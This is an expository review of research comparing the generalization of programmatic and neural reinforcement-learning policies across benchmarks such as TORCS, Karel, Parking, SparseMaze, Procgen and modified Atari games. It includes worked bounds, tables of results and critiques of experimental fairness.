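Harvester may have been so hard for the network because the usual way to clear a field requires different turns when the network's inputs are identical. The robot sweeps back and forth, turning left at the east wall and right at the west wall, but its readings and previous action are the same at both walls. A slower sweep that goes back over each emptied row could distinguish the walls, because the robot would have picked up a marker just before reaching one wall but not the other. The network did not learn any such method that carried over to the large grid.

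### Parking, with both sides retrained

Rajabpour and colleagues describe training both new programs and new networks for only one of the three benchmarks, parking. The programs were state machines, which they trained using the method of Inala and colleagues. The networks were deep Q-networks (DQN), which learn to estimate the return each available action will bring. DQN requires a limited set of actions, so they divided the car's continuous controls into a few levels. They chose DQN after it outperformed PPO and DDPG in preliminary runs.

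As already noted, the networks came out slightly ahead on mean test success, and the programs on the train-test gap and on complete solutions.

In the original 2020 parking result, the best of five state machines got a perfect test score. If only 2 machines in 30 do that well, a batch of five contains one about 29% of the time. The 2020 result may have been a little lucky, or that version of the method may have been more reliable than the later one. Either way, choosing a policy by its training record worked for the later machines but not for the networks.

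The remedies that worked in TORCS and Karel are missing here. The 2025 paper describes no reduced set of inputs for the parking networks and no more cautious version of their reward. The parking task came with a safety check and no reward, so the researchers had to write one. If T is the maximum length of an episode, the car receives 2T for reaching the exit and −2T for an unsafe action, and either event ends the episode. At every other step it receives

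r = −(2|x − x_goal| + |y − y_goal|) − 1

This reward isn't especially cautious. Suppose a car sits still where its weighted distance from the goal, the expression in brackets, is 3. It loses 4 per step, or 4T over a full episode. If it crashes at once, it loses about 2T. Without discounting, a car that can't find its way out does better to crash than to wait. Networks that already solve the training spaces don't need to crash, but the reward does little to encourage a wide margin from the other cars, and the tighter test spaces reduce that margin. A larger crash penalty might help, but this is uncertain because Inala and colleagues tried five penalties for their own network and it still failed to generalize.

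The need for a loop is unlikely to explain the networks' difficulty. Rajabpour and colleagues point out that the car acts repeatedly anyway, so the repetition comes from its interaction with the environment. A plain decision tree that received the previous action could alternate between driving forward and reversing. The researchers still could not find a network that generalized reliably, meaning that whenever it mastered the training spaces, it also succeeded in the test spaces.

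### Comparisons with more than one difference

Rajabpour and colleagues dispute the earlier papers because the programmatic and neural policies compared there also differed in their inputs, in how thoroughly training optimized the reward, and in where the search began. If a network succeeds once it has a different reward or input, the first network did not fail because it was a network.

That reasoning is sound, and one success is enough to refute the claim that networks cannot generalize on a given benchmark, but it doesn't show that the form of the policy makes no difference. In TORCS, a full test would train both programs and networks under each reward. Results have been reported for every combination except programs with the cautious reward. Those programs might perform much as before, in which case the two kinds of policy would look about equal. Or they might improve on the hardest tracks,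 where the 2019 programs often crashed, and again outperform networks, with both doing better than under the original reward.

The uneven treatment is defensible because the question was whether networks could do what programs had already done, and the programs had needed no help. The researchers did, however, choose the remedy after seeing how the networks failed. They lowered β because the cars had gone too fast. That is a good test of their explanation, but an engineer who doesn't yet know the next track would have to guess that caution will help there.

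The starting point of the search is another of these differences, and it affects how well the programs drive. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from networks trained by DDPG instead of the hand-written controller, the resulting agents failed on multiple tracks, so the policy language alone did not guarantee dependable driving.

In Karel, the network's new inputs came from the programs' own language, so someone had already decided that "is the front clear?" was worth sensing and that the robot's coordinates were not. Using these inputs made the comparison fairer, but it no longer tests whether a network could find such features itself. Rajabpour and colleagues attribute the benefit of the shorter input to fewer spurious correlations, because a network tends to use every input it has, including those that merely coincided with the right action in training. The state machines' switching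 conditions, by contrast, often depend on a single variable.

*Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) tests networks that learn to attend to only part of their input, instead of borrowing features from a language. The tests use unseen levels of Procgen, a collection of video games with computer-generated levels. These networks significantly outperformed otherwise similar dense networks in most of the games and did at least as well in the rest. A simpler method, which learned a mask over the input itself, helped only inconsistently and sometimes did harm. The paper's explanation is that the choice of what to ignore must also carry over to new levels. So networks can benefit from learned sparsity, but giving them a hand-picked list of readings removes a difficult part of the problem. New levels of the same game are also a milder change than a grid with more than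 60 times the area.

Uneven baselines are a problem in robotics too. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) compares studies in which programs control robots with studies of learned policies, many of them tested on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters the objects, layouts and instructions of manipulation tasks. Most studies of program-based methods take their scores for π0.5, a learned robot policy, from two earlier evaluations. But one study reports a 32% success rate for π0.5 under its own protocol, and another lists both 11% and 50% in one table, the higher figure for a version fine-tuned on related tasks. A program-based system that scored 40% would beat the 11% baseline but lose to the 50% one. The systems also differ in what they may explore before the test. One of them, RAX, may explore training scenes and up to five episodes on altered layouts, but never the test states.

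### Two conclusions from the same benchmarks

Rajabpour and colleagues presented their findings differently in the two versions of the paper. According to the 2025 title, common benchmarks undervalue the generalization power of programmatic policies. On this view, programs have a special strength, but TORCS, Karel and Parking don't reveal it because they are too easy for neural networks. The researchers therefore call for harder benchmarks and offer one, a maze that requires a data structure such as a stack or a queue.

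In the 2026 abstract, Rajabpour and colleagues write of the earlier experiments that "much of the observed gap arises from uncontrolled experimental factors". They no longer start from the premise that programs have an unrecognized advantage, and they advise researchers to ask whether a suitable policy exists in the chosen class and whether training can find it. An early form of this view appeared in the 2025 paper, which said that the representation did not cause the difference in generalization in TORCS.

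The TORCS and Karel results support the 2026 conclusion better than the 2025 title. They show that networks can pass tests that earlier networks failed, which is evidence about the earlier comparisons. They give no sign that programs have a hidden strength. Evidence for that would have to come from a task on which programs still do better than networks when both have the same information.

The 2026 abstract names all three benchmarks and says that neural policies "can match or exceed" programs after a few modifications, but this fits Parking less well. In the 2025 figures, it is true of Parking only by mean test success. No one seems to have independently replicated any of the three experiments yet, and the teams whose results were questioned do not seem to have published a reply.

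## Why would a program extrapolate where a network does not?

The literature on programmatic policies suggests four reasons why a program might keep working outside its training environments. It may read few inputs, it can loop and store information, it comes from a small policy class, and the search that finds it may optimize the reward less thoroughly than gradient descent does. Each reason fits some but not all of the results in TORCS, Karel and Parking. These reasons are not unique to programs, since an engineer can also give a network fewer inputs, attach a memory to it or stop its training early.

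### Few inputs

A rule that never reads the size of the grid can't change its behavior when the grid grows. The right-hand rule for mazes is a good example, and Rajabpour and colleagues mention it as a strategy that a robot can learn when it senses only the squares around it. In Karel's language it looks like this:

```
while not markersPresent:
    if rightIsClear:
        turnRight
        move
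    else:
        if frontIsClear:
            move
        else:
            turnLeft
```

The program distinguishes three situations: an opening on the right, a wall on the right with a clear path ahead, and walls on the right and ahead.

Suppose the corridors are one square wide and none of them loops back on itself. The robot passes between any two neighboring squares at most twice, once in each direction, before it has seen the whole maze. A maze with k open squares has k − 1 such connections, so the robot makes at most 2(k − 1) moves. Dead ends require the most turning, because the robot must turn left twice before it can move again, so each move takes at most three actions and the whole maze takes at most 6(k − 1). If half the squares are open, that comes to 186 actions in an 8×8 maze and 29,994 in a 100×100 maze. The longer trip can take 161 times as many actions, but the robot meets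 the same three situations in both mazes.

This argument holds for networks as well, and it explains why the small Karel network of the re-test could move to the large grid.

Networks can have trouble when their input changes with the size of the problem. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) reports this in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in a whole string at once and usually receives a code for each symbol's position. When transformers were trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, their first-layer activations looked similar at lengths 40 and 50 but completely different at length 150. The researchers suspect that unfamiliar position codes cause much of the failure on longer strings. Networks that read one symbol at a time don't have this problem.

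Having few inputs can't be the whole explanation, though. The LSTM network in the LEAPS experiments had the same five readings as the programs and still failed on the large maze, while LEAPS's own programs lost most of their return on TopOff and Harvester. A program that never reads the size of its environment can still depend on it through a loop with a fixed count. A policy can also have too few inputs. In an open space with scattered walls, a robot following the right-hand rule may circle one block of wall forever because it can't tell from its readings that it has been there before.

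### Loops and memory

Storage matters more than loops, because some tasks need storage that grows with the size of the instance. A loop lets a short rule act for any number of steps, but a policy without loops can also repeat an action because it runs again at every step.

Suppose a machine must read a string of n bits and then write it backwards. There are 2ⁿ possible strings, and each requires a different output, so the machine must be in a different state after reading each one. A machine with k bits of memory has only 2ᵏ states, so it must fail on some strings of every length greater than k, however well we train it. A stack solves the problem because it can grow with the input. Only its top item is accessible, so the machine can push each bit onto the stack as it reads and then take the bits off in reverse order.

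The Chomsky hierarchy ranks such tasks by whether they need a fixed amount of memory, a stack, or a tape on which every entry is accessible. Delétang and colleagues used it to predict which networks would generalize to longer strings. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks with strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The models included plain recurrent networks (RNNs), LSTMs, transformers, and recurrent networks with a stack or a tape attached. For five of the tasks, the table gives the percentage of output symbols that the best model of each type got right on the longer strings. Guessing scores 50% on all five.

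| Task | Memory needed | RNN | LSTM | Transformer | RNN with stack | RNN with tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s even? (parity) | one bit | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse a string | stack | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Write a string twice | tape | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| Add binary numbers | tape | 50.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 100.0 |
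| Multiply binary numbers | tape, many steps | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |

The second row is the most useful here because gradient descent trained all five networks, and those with suitable storage generalized. Delétang and colleagues looked inside the stack network and found that it used the textbook method of pushing symbols until the input ended and then popping them. So a policy can use a stack without being written as code, but someone has to provide the stack, just as someone decides which data structures a programming language includes.

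These experiments are easier than reinforcement learning in one respect, because the network receives the correct output for every position during training, whereas a policy may receive only a single reward at the end of an episode. Delétang and colleagues also report the best result from ten random seeds, and they caution that suitable weights may exist even when training fails to find them.

Expandable storage cannot explain the original results for programs. The parking machines needed at most four modes. Karel's language has no variables or lists, so its programs store only their position in the code and the count of any "repeat" loop. A robot could also record information by placing markers on the floor, but the networks had that option too. Any advantage programs get from expandable storage would have to show up on other benchmarks.

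### Transformers on longer problems

Research on length generalization, the ability to solve problems longer than those in training, has since concentrated on transformers. In the most systematic recent comparison, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on problems of size 8 to 32 and tested them up to size 256. They used three model sizes and nine ways of encoding position, with five random seeds for each combination. They counted a task as solved if at least one trained network scored above 90% at every size, on a scale where guessing scores 0%.

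Some tasks passed easily, such as deciding which of two symbols is more common in a string, while others passed in only a few configurations. A single lookup, which finds an earlier occurrence of a symbol and reports what followed it, extended to size 256 in 5 of the 27 configurations, but chains of two or three lookups did not extend in any.

Bracket matching helps test whether transformers fail to extrapolate because they lack a stack. With one type of bracket, the network only has to count how many are open. With two types, as in "([])", it must remember their order, which requires a stack if nesting can be arbitrarily deep. When nesting was unlimited, only one seed in one configuration reached size 256 with one bracket type, and that network had no position codes. No network reached that size with two types. But the transformers also failed to extrapolate when nesting was limited to four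 levels, which requires only a fixed amount of memory, so lack of storage can't be the only obstacle. Removing position codes isn't a general solution either, because other tasks needed some form of them.

The abstract of *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong et al., 2026) describes a similar split for shortest-path problems. The models transferred well to unseen maps but consistently failed when the path was longer than those in training. Reinforcement learning made training more stable without extending this limit, and extra computation at test time improved performance but did not fix the failures on longer paths.

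A transformer does better when it can write out intermediate steps, which give it a loop and storage that grows with the problem. Altabaa and colleagues tested five pretrained language models that had to answer directly, and the models failed most of the tasks at size 128. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved all the tasks at that size except bracket matching, binary addition and one lookup task. The researchers think the answer format caused the failures on bracket matching.

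Another remedy is to build the structure of the computation into the network. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer with 280 learnable parameters that simplifies a nested expression by one level per pass. They trained it on expressions one and two levels deep. It then evaluated Boolean expressions (combinations of true and false) without error, and they proved that it does so for expressions of any length. It also scored 100% on tests of modular arithmetic and nested list operations. This unusually strong result shows that networks can extrapolate in this way. However, the designers supplied the step that the network repeats, so it had much less to learn than an ordinary transformer.

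Programs and networks that generalize may be linked more directly. As *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) recounts, Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that a transformer can generalize to longer inputs on a task if a simple enough program solves it in RASP, a small language modeled on the operations of a transformer. Altabaa and colleagues tested a related language based on counting. They used whether a task has a program in that language to predict whether a transformer would generalize to longer inputs. The predictions were correct for 13 of 16 tasks, the best record of the seven theories they compared. The errors were predicting success on the two bracket tasks with limited nesting and failure on the single lookup.

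### A small policy class

In 2018, Verma and colleagues argued that restricting a program's syntax builds in a preference for some policies over others, and that this preference helps with generalization. In a simple version of this idea from statistical learning theory, a learner with few policies to choose from is less likely to pick one that did well in training by luck.

Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that we score policies on n training environments, drawn independently from one distribution. For one policy fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard result about averages) says that its training average differs from its true average by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). But a learner chooses its policy after seeing the scores, so we want the guarantee to hold for every policy in the class at once. Adding up the probabilities for all |Π| policies gives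 at most 2|Π|e^(−2nε²). If we set this equal to a small probability δ and solve for ε, we get

ε = √((ln|Π| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, no policy in the class has a train-test gap larger than ε on new environments from the same distribution. Here is the bound for four classes, with δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000:

| Policy class | Natural log of its size | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Programs of 20 tokens, from 30 symbols | 68 | 0.19 |
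| Programs of 40 tokens, from 30 symbols | 136 | 0.26 |
| Lookup tables with 80 rows and 5 actions | 129 | 0.26 |
| Networks with 10,000 weights of 32 bits | 221,807 | 10.5 |

A 20-token program that solves all 1,000 training environments will average at least 0.81 on new ones, unless the training environments were an unlucky draw. The same bound is useless for the network, because it limits the gap between average scores on training and new environments to 10.5, and that gap can't exceed 1 anyway. The network would need about 3.1 million training environments to get the same guarantee.

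A vacuous bound leaves open whether the network will fail. If the 280 parameters of Ito and colleagues' transformer take 32 bits each, the bound for 1,000 training problems is 1.76, which is also vacuous, yet that network is exact at every length. Counting weights also overstates how many different policies a network can produce. If the small Karel network is deterministic, it is equivalent to one of the lookup tables in the third row, so its bound is 0.26, the same as for a 40-token program.

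The more serious limitation is that the bound covers only new draws from the training distribution. If the training set is a thousand 8×8 rooms, the bound applies only to other 8×8 rooms. Suppose a robot always starts at the west wall, facing east. The programs "repeat seven times: move" and "while the front is clear: move" are about equally long and behave identically in every empty 8×8 room, so the bound is the same for both. Only the second crosses a 100×100 room, but the size of the class gives no reason to prefer it.

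Even within one distribution, the argument depends on having many training environments, and the early experiments often had few. The 2018 racing programs trained on a single track. With n = 1, the bound for a 20-token program is 6.0, which is as useless as the network's. So this theorem doesn't explain why those programs transferred to new tracks.

### Weaker optimization

A learner that stops short of the best training score may leave a margin that helps on new tracks. In racing, for example, a car at speed v on a bend of radius r needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. If its tires can supply at most a, its highest safe speed is √(ar). A driver who takes the sharpest training bend, of radius r, at a fraction k of that speed can take any bend with a radius of at least k²r without slowing down. At 70% of the limit, the driver can handle bends with about half the radius, but at 99% the radius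 can be only about 2% smaller.

This simple model assumes a driver who doesn't slow down for sharper bends. The program printed in 2018 behaves roughly this way because its target engine speed is nearly constant. A network that had learned to brake based on its sensor readings could be fast and safe, but the TORCS re-test suggests that the original racing networks had not learned to do this.

Weak optimization doesn't explain the result in the Karel maze, where the LEAPS programs and the LSTM network both earned the full return in training. Falling short of the best score also doesn't always leave a useful margin. A car may be slow because it weaves from side to side, which will not help it on a narrower track. The parking machines did poorly in training on average and worse in the test. Weak optimization helps when the policy happens to fall short in a way that suits the test conditions,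 so an engineer who wants such a margin would do better to build it into the reward.

### Expressivity and discoverability

In the 2026 version of their paper, Rajabpour and colleagues replace this list of causes with two conditions: the policy class must contain a generalizing policy (expressivity), and the search must be able to find it (discoverability). They add that the languages in the earlier papers produce policy classes similar to those of neural networks. On their account, both kinds of policy were expressive enough, and the changes to input and reward helped gradient descent find solutions that the neural policy class already contained.

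The conditions are hard to meet together because the search evaluates policies only by their training return. The two programs for crossing a room earn the same return on 8×8 grids, so a search that tries "repeat" first may stop there, even though it is the wrong program. Discoverability therefore depends on which policy the search selects among those with equal training returns.

Several experiments vary one condition at a time. LEAPS and the hill climbing in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* search for programs in the same language, so the better results of hill climbing are due to discoverability. The plain recurrent network and the one with a stack differ mainly in expressivity, at least for networks with finite memory. In theory, recurrent networks can compute any computable function, but the proofs assume unlimited precision and steps.

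On other tasks, networks fail even though the architecture can represent a solution. Altabaa and colleagues' transformers could not learn parity even on strings of eight bits. Only 256 such strings exist, yet accuracy on the training examples stayed between 49.7% and 59.1%. The transformers failed to fit their training data, so the problem arose before extrapolation. In another task, the transformer had to determine whether a given connection exists in a graph. It failed to learn this from the final answer alone but succeeded when the researchers gave it feedback on every connection. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the feedback changed only how discoverable the solution was.

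In Karel, the re-tests changed what the network could represent as well as improving the search. No memoryless network with only the local readings can climb the staircase, and adding the previous action to the input made a solution possible. The claim that the re-tests only improved the search fits the LSTM better, since it already had the memory to represent a solution but training did not find one that lasted.

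The size of the generalizing policy also matters. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning (2024)*, a theoretical study of programs for grid worlds, separates the question of whether an optimal program exists from the question of how long it must be. With 30 symbols, each extra token multiplies the number of candidate programs by up to 30, so a search may be very unlikely to find a long program even if it exists.

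A network is sometimes more compact than a program. Altabaa and colleagues proved that for one family of lookup tasks, indexed by a number m, any program in the counting-based language must have a size of at least order 2^m/m. A single attention head, the part of a transformer that retrieves information from other positions, can do the same tasks with a width of order m. At m = 20, ignoring constant factors, the program's size is at least about 52,000, while the attention head's width is 20. Whether a rule counts as short depends on the language used to write it.

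### SparseMaze

Rajabpour and colleagues wanted a benchmark on which programs have a real advantage. Karel's original maze always has a wall to follow, so a robot needs little memory. Their alternative, SparseMaze, has corridors two squares wide and fewer walls. They describe a robot that senses only the squares around it, so it must remember where it has been to find the shortest path. They trained on 20×20 grids and tested on 100×100 grids.

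They generated the programs with FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly proposes new versions of a program, building on those that score well in an automatic evaluation. The language model was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5-Coder, which wrote the programs in Python. The neural policy was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network similar to an LSTM. They trained it with PPO for five million steps and gave it its previous action as an extra input.

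| Policy | Return on 20×20 | Return on 100×100 | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch program | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| PPO with GRU | 0.09 | 0.11 | 30 |

After 21 rounds, FunSearch had produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm for shortest paths. The algorithm puts the starting square in a queue, then repeatedly takes out the oldest square and adds that square's unvisited open neighbors. Nearer squares come out of the queue before more distant ones, so the first path to reach the goal is a shortest one. The queue and the list of visited squares grow with the maze, and a fixed-size network lacks storage that can grow this way.

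The program that Rajabpour and colleagues print doesn't solve the task they describe. It reads the full wall map, the robot's coordinates and the goal's position, and computes a complete route before the robot takes a step. The prompt gave the language model instructions for accessing all of these. The program never uses the local observation, which was also available and has four values (whether the front, left and right are clear, and whether a marker is present). Rajabpour and colleagues partly acknowledge the problem when they note that breadth-first search assumes the agent can "jump around" the state space. A program with a map can do this in memory, even though a robot that must walk can't do it physically.

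The network's input almost certainly did not include a map. Rajabpour and colleagues say that the input included the previous action but don't list the rest. They describe the problem as one of local sensing, as in Karel, and the environment's standard observation consists of the four local values. If the network received these values, it had to search for the goal without being given its location, while the program had that location. In that case, the comparison changes both the policy class and the information available to the policy, which is the flaw that the same researchers found in the earlier papers.

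The network's scores also don't show whether it can extrapolate, because it had not learned the small maze. The standard deviations of 0.29 and 0.32 are about what all-or-nothing outcomes would produce, so it seems the robot reached the goal in roughly one episode in ten on each grid. Although the paper presents SparseMaze as a shortest-path problem, the reward, according to the prompt, is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. A long route would therefore score as well as the shortest one if it reached the goal within the step limit.

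The 2026 version does not seem to change this. Its abstract names only TORCS, Karel and Parking as re-evaluated benchmarks. The project page still describes SparseMaze as requiring stacks or queues, reports the same breadth-first search, and mentions no new inputs for either policy.

One way to make the test fair is to restrict the program to the four local readings. A Python program could still work out its position by counting its moves and turns, record which squares it has visited, and retrace its steps when there are no unvisited squares nearby. By the same count as for the wall follower, this would take fewer than 60,000 actions on a 100×100 grid. If FunSearch found such a program and recurrent networks with the same readings kept failing, that would be good evidence that access to growing storage gives programs an advantage.

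The other way is to give the network the wall map and the goal. I expect it would still struggle on the larger grid. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers that saw the whole graph but could not learn to tell whether one node is reachable from another, even with eight nodes. Tong and colleagues' models failed on paths longer than those in training. GPT-5 with reasoning did much better, and Altabaa and colleagues do not list reachability among the exceptions, so the result may depend heavily on whether the network can write down intermediate steps.

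## How well do neural policies generalize when their training is varied?

Neural policies trained on thousands of varied environments can do almost as well in new environments of the same kind as they did in training. The networks in the early comparisons trained on much less variety, either a single race track or small Karel grids. Varied training helps mainly because the test environments then resemble the training ones, and there is less evidence that it helps a network outside the range it trained on.

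### Two ways to vary an environment

In procedural generation, a program turns a random number, called a seed, into a level with its own layout and obstacles. Because a seed always produces the same level, researchers can train on one set of seeds and test on another.

Domain randomization varies a simulator's settings, such as colors, lighting or friction. Roboticists use it to prepare a policy for the real world, which they hope will look like one more variation of the simulator. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tried a similar method on a video game, covering random rectangles of the screen with random colors. This raised scores on new levels for a network trained on only 500 levels.

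### CoinRun and Procgen

Cobbe and colleagues used their game CoinRun, whose levels are procedurally generated. A character starts at the left end of a level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the right end. They trained some networks on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, all for 256 million steps. They compared a simple network of three convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns) with a deeper one. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs.

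| Training levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 97.9 | 70.5 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 95.7 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 90.2 | 78.4 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 89.2 | 87.6 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 90.0 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved about two thirds of the new levels. With 16,000, the gap between the deeper network's training and test scores shrank from 33 points to less than one. The simple network's gap also nearly closed, but about a third of that change came from lower scores on the training levels.

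The same researchers ran an experiment closer to Karel, using mazes 3 to 25 squares wide. A network with an LSTM memory received as input only the 9×9 patch around its position. After training on 1,000 mazes, it solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones. After training on 128,000, it solved 99% of both the training mazes and new ones.

Given this result, the recurrent network's failure in SparseMaze is only weak evidence that recurrent networks can't learn such mazes, because it had about a fiftieth of the training that the LSTM had here. It probably also saw less of its surroundings, so more training might not have been enough.

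In the maze experiment, the network needed tens of thousands of mazes to become about as reliable as the nine-line right-hand rule from the previous section. That rule would reach every goal given enough time, because the mazes were generated with Kruskal's algorithm, which produces no closed loops. A program search would still have to find the rule, but the rule is short and a handful of mazes might be enough to identify it.

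*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to the 16 games of Procgen. Networks strongly overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between performance on training levels and new levels took as many as 10,000 training levels. Wider networks did better on new levels, even though the widest had about 16 times as many parameters as the narrowest, which counts against the simple idea that a smaller policy class generalizes better.

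In another Procgen experiment, the networks always played the same levels in the same order and went back to the start after a failure. They rarely got past the twentieth level. Most became competent at the first several, but almost nothing they had learned carried over when the researchers shuffled the levels.

If a racing network trains on only one track, its crash on another is weak evidence of what networks can do with more varied training. But the racing programs of 2018 also had only one training track, and they finished the unseen ones. Programs may therefore have their clearest advantage when varied training is unavailable.

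### Atari agents on easier versions of their games

Most Atari research still trains and tests an agent on the same version of a game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested such agents on modified games. They made the variants with HackAtari, a tool they built that overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs. Most of the changes make the game easier or alter only its appearance. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games and got no practice on the variants.

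The table shows typical scores before and after a change for two of the six algorithms that learned from screen images. PPO is the algorithm from the Karel re-test, and IMPALA collects experience from many copies of a game at once.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all the cars on the road stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
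| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies stay still | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

Agents can fail at Pong when the computer opponent stops moving, and the reason is known. The opponent normally follows the ball up and down, so an agent can track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

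About 130 people also each played one of 15 games. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice, they played the original and then a variant. Average human scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, whereas IMPALA, the most robust of the image-based methods, lost more than half its score on 10.

Some of the drops in score make the failure look worse than it is. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys, so removing the monkeys removes those points. But the player can also score by collecting fruit and reaching the young kangaroo, so a score of zero means the agents did neither.

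Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that received the objects in the scene instead of raw pixels. Color changes barely affected most of these agents, but most gameplay changes still lowered their performance. In Boxing, a network given masks marking the objects scored 94 in the original game, 80 when its fighter turned red, and −53 when the two fighters swapped places. The pixel-based PPO network fell from 99 to −1 after the color change but still scored 57 after the swap.

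SCoBots, object-based agents that the researchers describe as using decision trees, had the smallest overall loss, 20%. This is some evidence for programmatic policies, because the neural agents with object inputs lost more. However, the exact inputs differed, and IMPALA averaged higher than expert human players on the variants despite its larger losses.

How the input describes the objects matters as well. Agents usually receive positions measured from a corner of the screen. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, measured them from a chosen reference object, usually the player:

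relative position = object's position − player's position

If the player is at (20, 50) and a target is at (25, 50), the network receives the target's relative position, (5, 0). These numbers stay the same if the whole scene moves, so the network doesn't have to learn the response again at every place on the screen. On 13 Atari games, using relative positions raised a transformer's score from 0.54 to 1.10, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. On HackAtari variants, the average performance loss fell from 30% to 4%.

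These networks' training was no more varied, but the new input gave them a regularity they might otherwise have needed many varied levels to learn. However, a person had to choose the reference object, much as a DSL's designer chooses its perception primitives.

Training without variation still has the same weakness. In *JAXtari* (2026), Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues rebuilt more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit their rules directly. PPO networks trained on the unmodified versions of 15 of these games generally scored lower on the modified versions.

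### Robots in unfamiliar kitchens

Robot policies now often train on many simulated scenes. One experiment in *RoboCasa365* (2026) trained policies on demonstrations of the same 17 basic tasks but varied the number of kitchens in the training data. It then tested the policies, without further training, in ten fixed target kitchens.

| Training kitchens | Made up of | Success in the target kitchens |
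|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 layouts, 1 visual style | 29.6% |
| 25 | 5 layouts, 5 styles | 39.6% |
| 2,500 | 50 layouts, 50 styles | 44.7% |

Adding four styles to the same five layouts gained ten points. Then training on a hundred times as many kitchens gained only five more. Variety helped but had quickly diminishing returns, and the robot still failed more than half of its attempts. We can't attribute all those failures to the new kitchens, because some tasks may be hard for the robot even in a kitchen it has trained on.

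### Coverage and extrapolation

After training on 16,000 CoinRun levels, a network has seen the obstacles, distances and combinations that a new level is likely to contain. The new level comes from the distribution that the training covered, so it is not an OOD test. Extrapolation would mean, for example, solving a 100×100 maze after training on mazes up to 25 squares wide. The maze experiment did not test this, and the policies may not manage it, since the shortest-path models in the previous section handled new maps but failed on longer paths.

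*Beyond Specialization* (2026) compares four robot navigation policies, each trained on a different map generator, with a fifth trained on all four generators. Every specialist failed on at least one unfamiliar type of layout. The one trained on mazes had learned a speed suited to corridors and ended up circling the goal. The fifth policy succeeded on all four types, but it had trained on all of them, so its success shows the value of training on more kinds of layout. Testing whether it extrapolates would require a generator it had not trained on.

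Varied training also covers only the features that the level generator changes. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward on every level, and training on more levels would not help the network tell them apart. Blüml and colleagues likewise warn that procedurally generated levels do not prevent a policy from learning the wrong goal, and they cite a 2022 study of such failures.

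Training in more environments also cannot supply an incentive that the reward leaves out. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies by having copies of a policy drive among one another on a map of a real city. The policies did worse than an earlier self-play system on two standard driving benchmarks. The researchers attributed this partly to cars exploiting the reward at traffic lights and having no incentive to stop at stop signs.

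Engineers who know where a policy will operate can often include that place in its training. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trains a driving policy in a simulator built from the new city's map. This is a sensible way to prepare a car, but the city is then no longer an unseen environment. The Karel re-test also relied on coverage in training, starting the network from every possible placement of the robot and goal on three tasks.

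Programmatic policies also need suitable training examples. *Investigation of the Generalisation Ability of Genetic Programming-evolved Scheduling Rules* (2026) examines short programs that assign jobs to machines in a factory. An evolutionary search found these programs by repeatedly altering and recombining candidates. They generalized well when the training and test problems were similar in scale or other settings, and also when the training problems had more jobs than the test problems but the same number of machines.

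### What variety costs

The CoinRun networks trained for about 25 times as many steps as the parking network of Inala and colleagues, which may help explain why the parking network did worse when its training range widened. A physical robot acting ten times a second would have to run continuously for 296 days to take CoinRun's 256 million steps. A harder version of the game, with coins scattered over many platforms, took about six billion steps to learn from an unlimited supply of levels.

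Computing time has become a smaller obstacle. In 2019, 200 million steps on one Procgen game took about 24 hours on a graphics processor. Delfosse and colleagues report 100 million steps of Atari training in under an hour from pixels, and in under 17 minutes from object inputs. Their pixel training is at least 12 times faster per step, although the games and hardware differ. But faster simulation does not reduce the number of steps a network needs, so it helps only where a good simulator exists. Someone also has to write the generator and decide what should vary.

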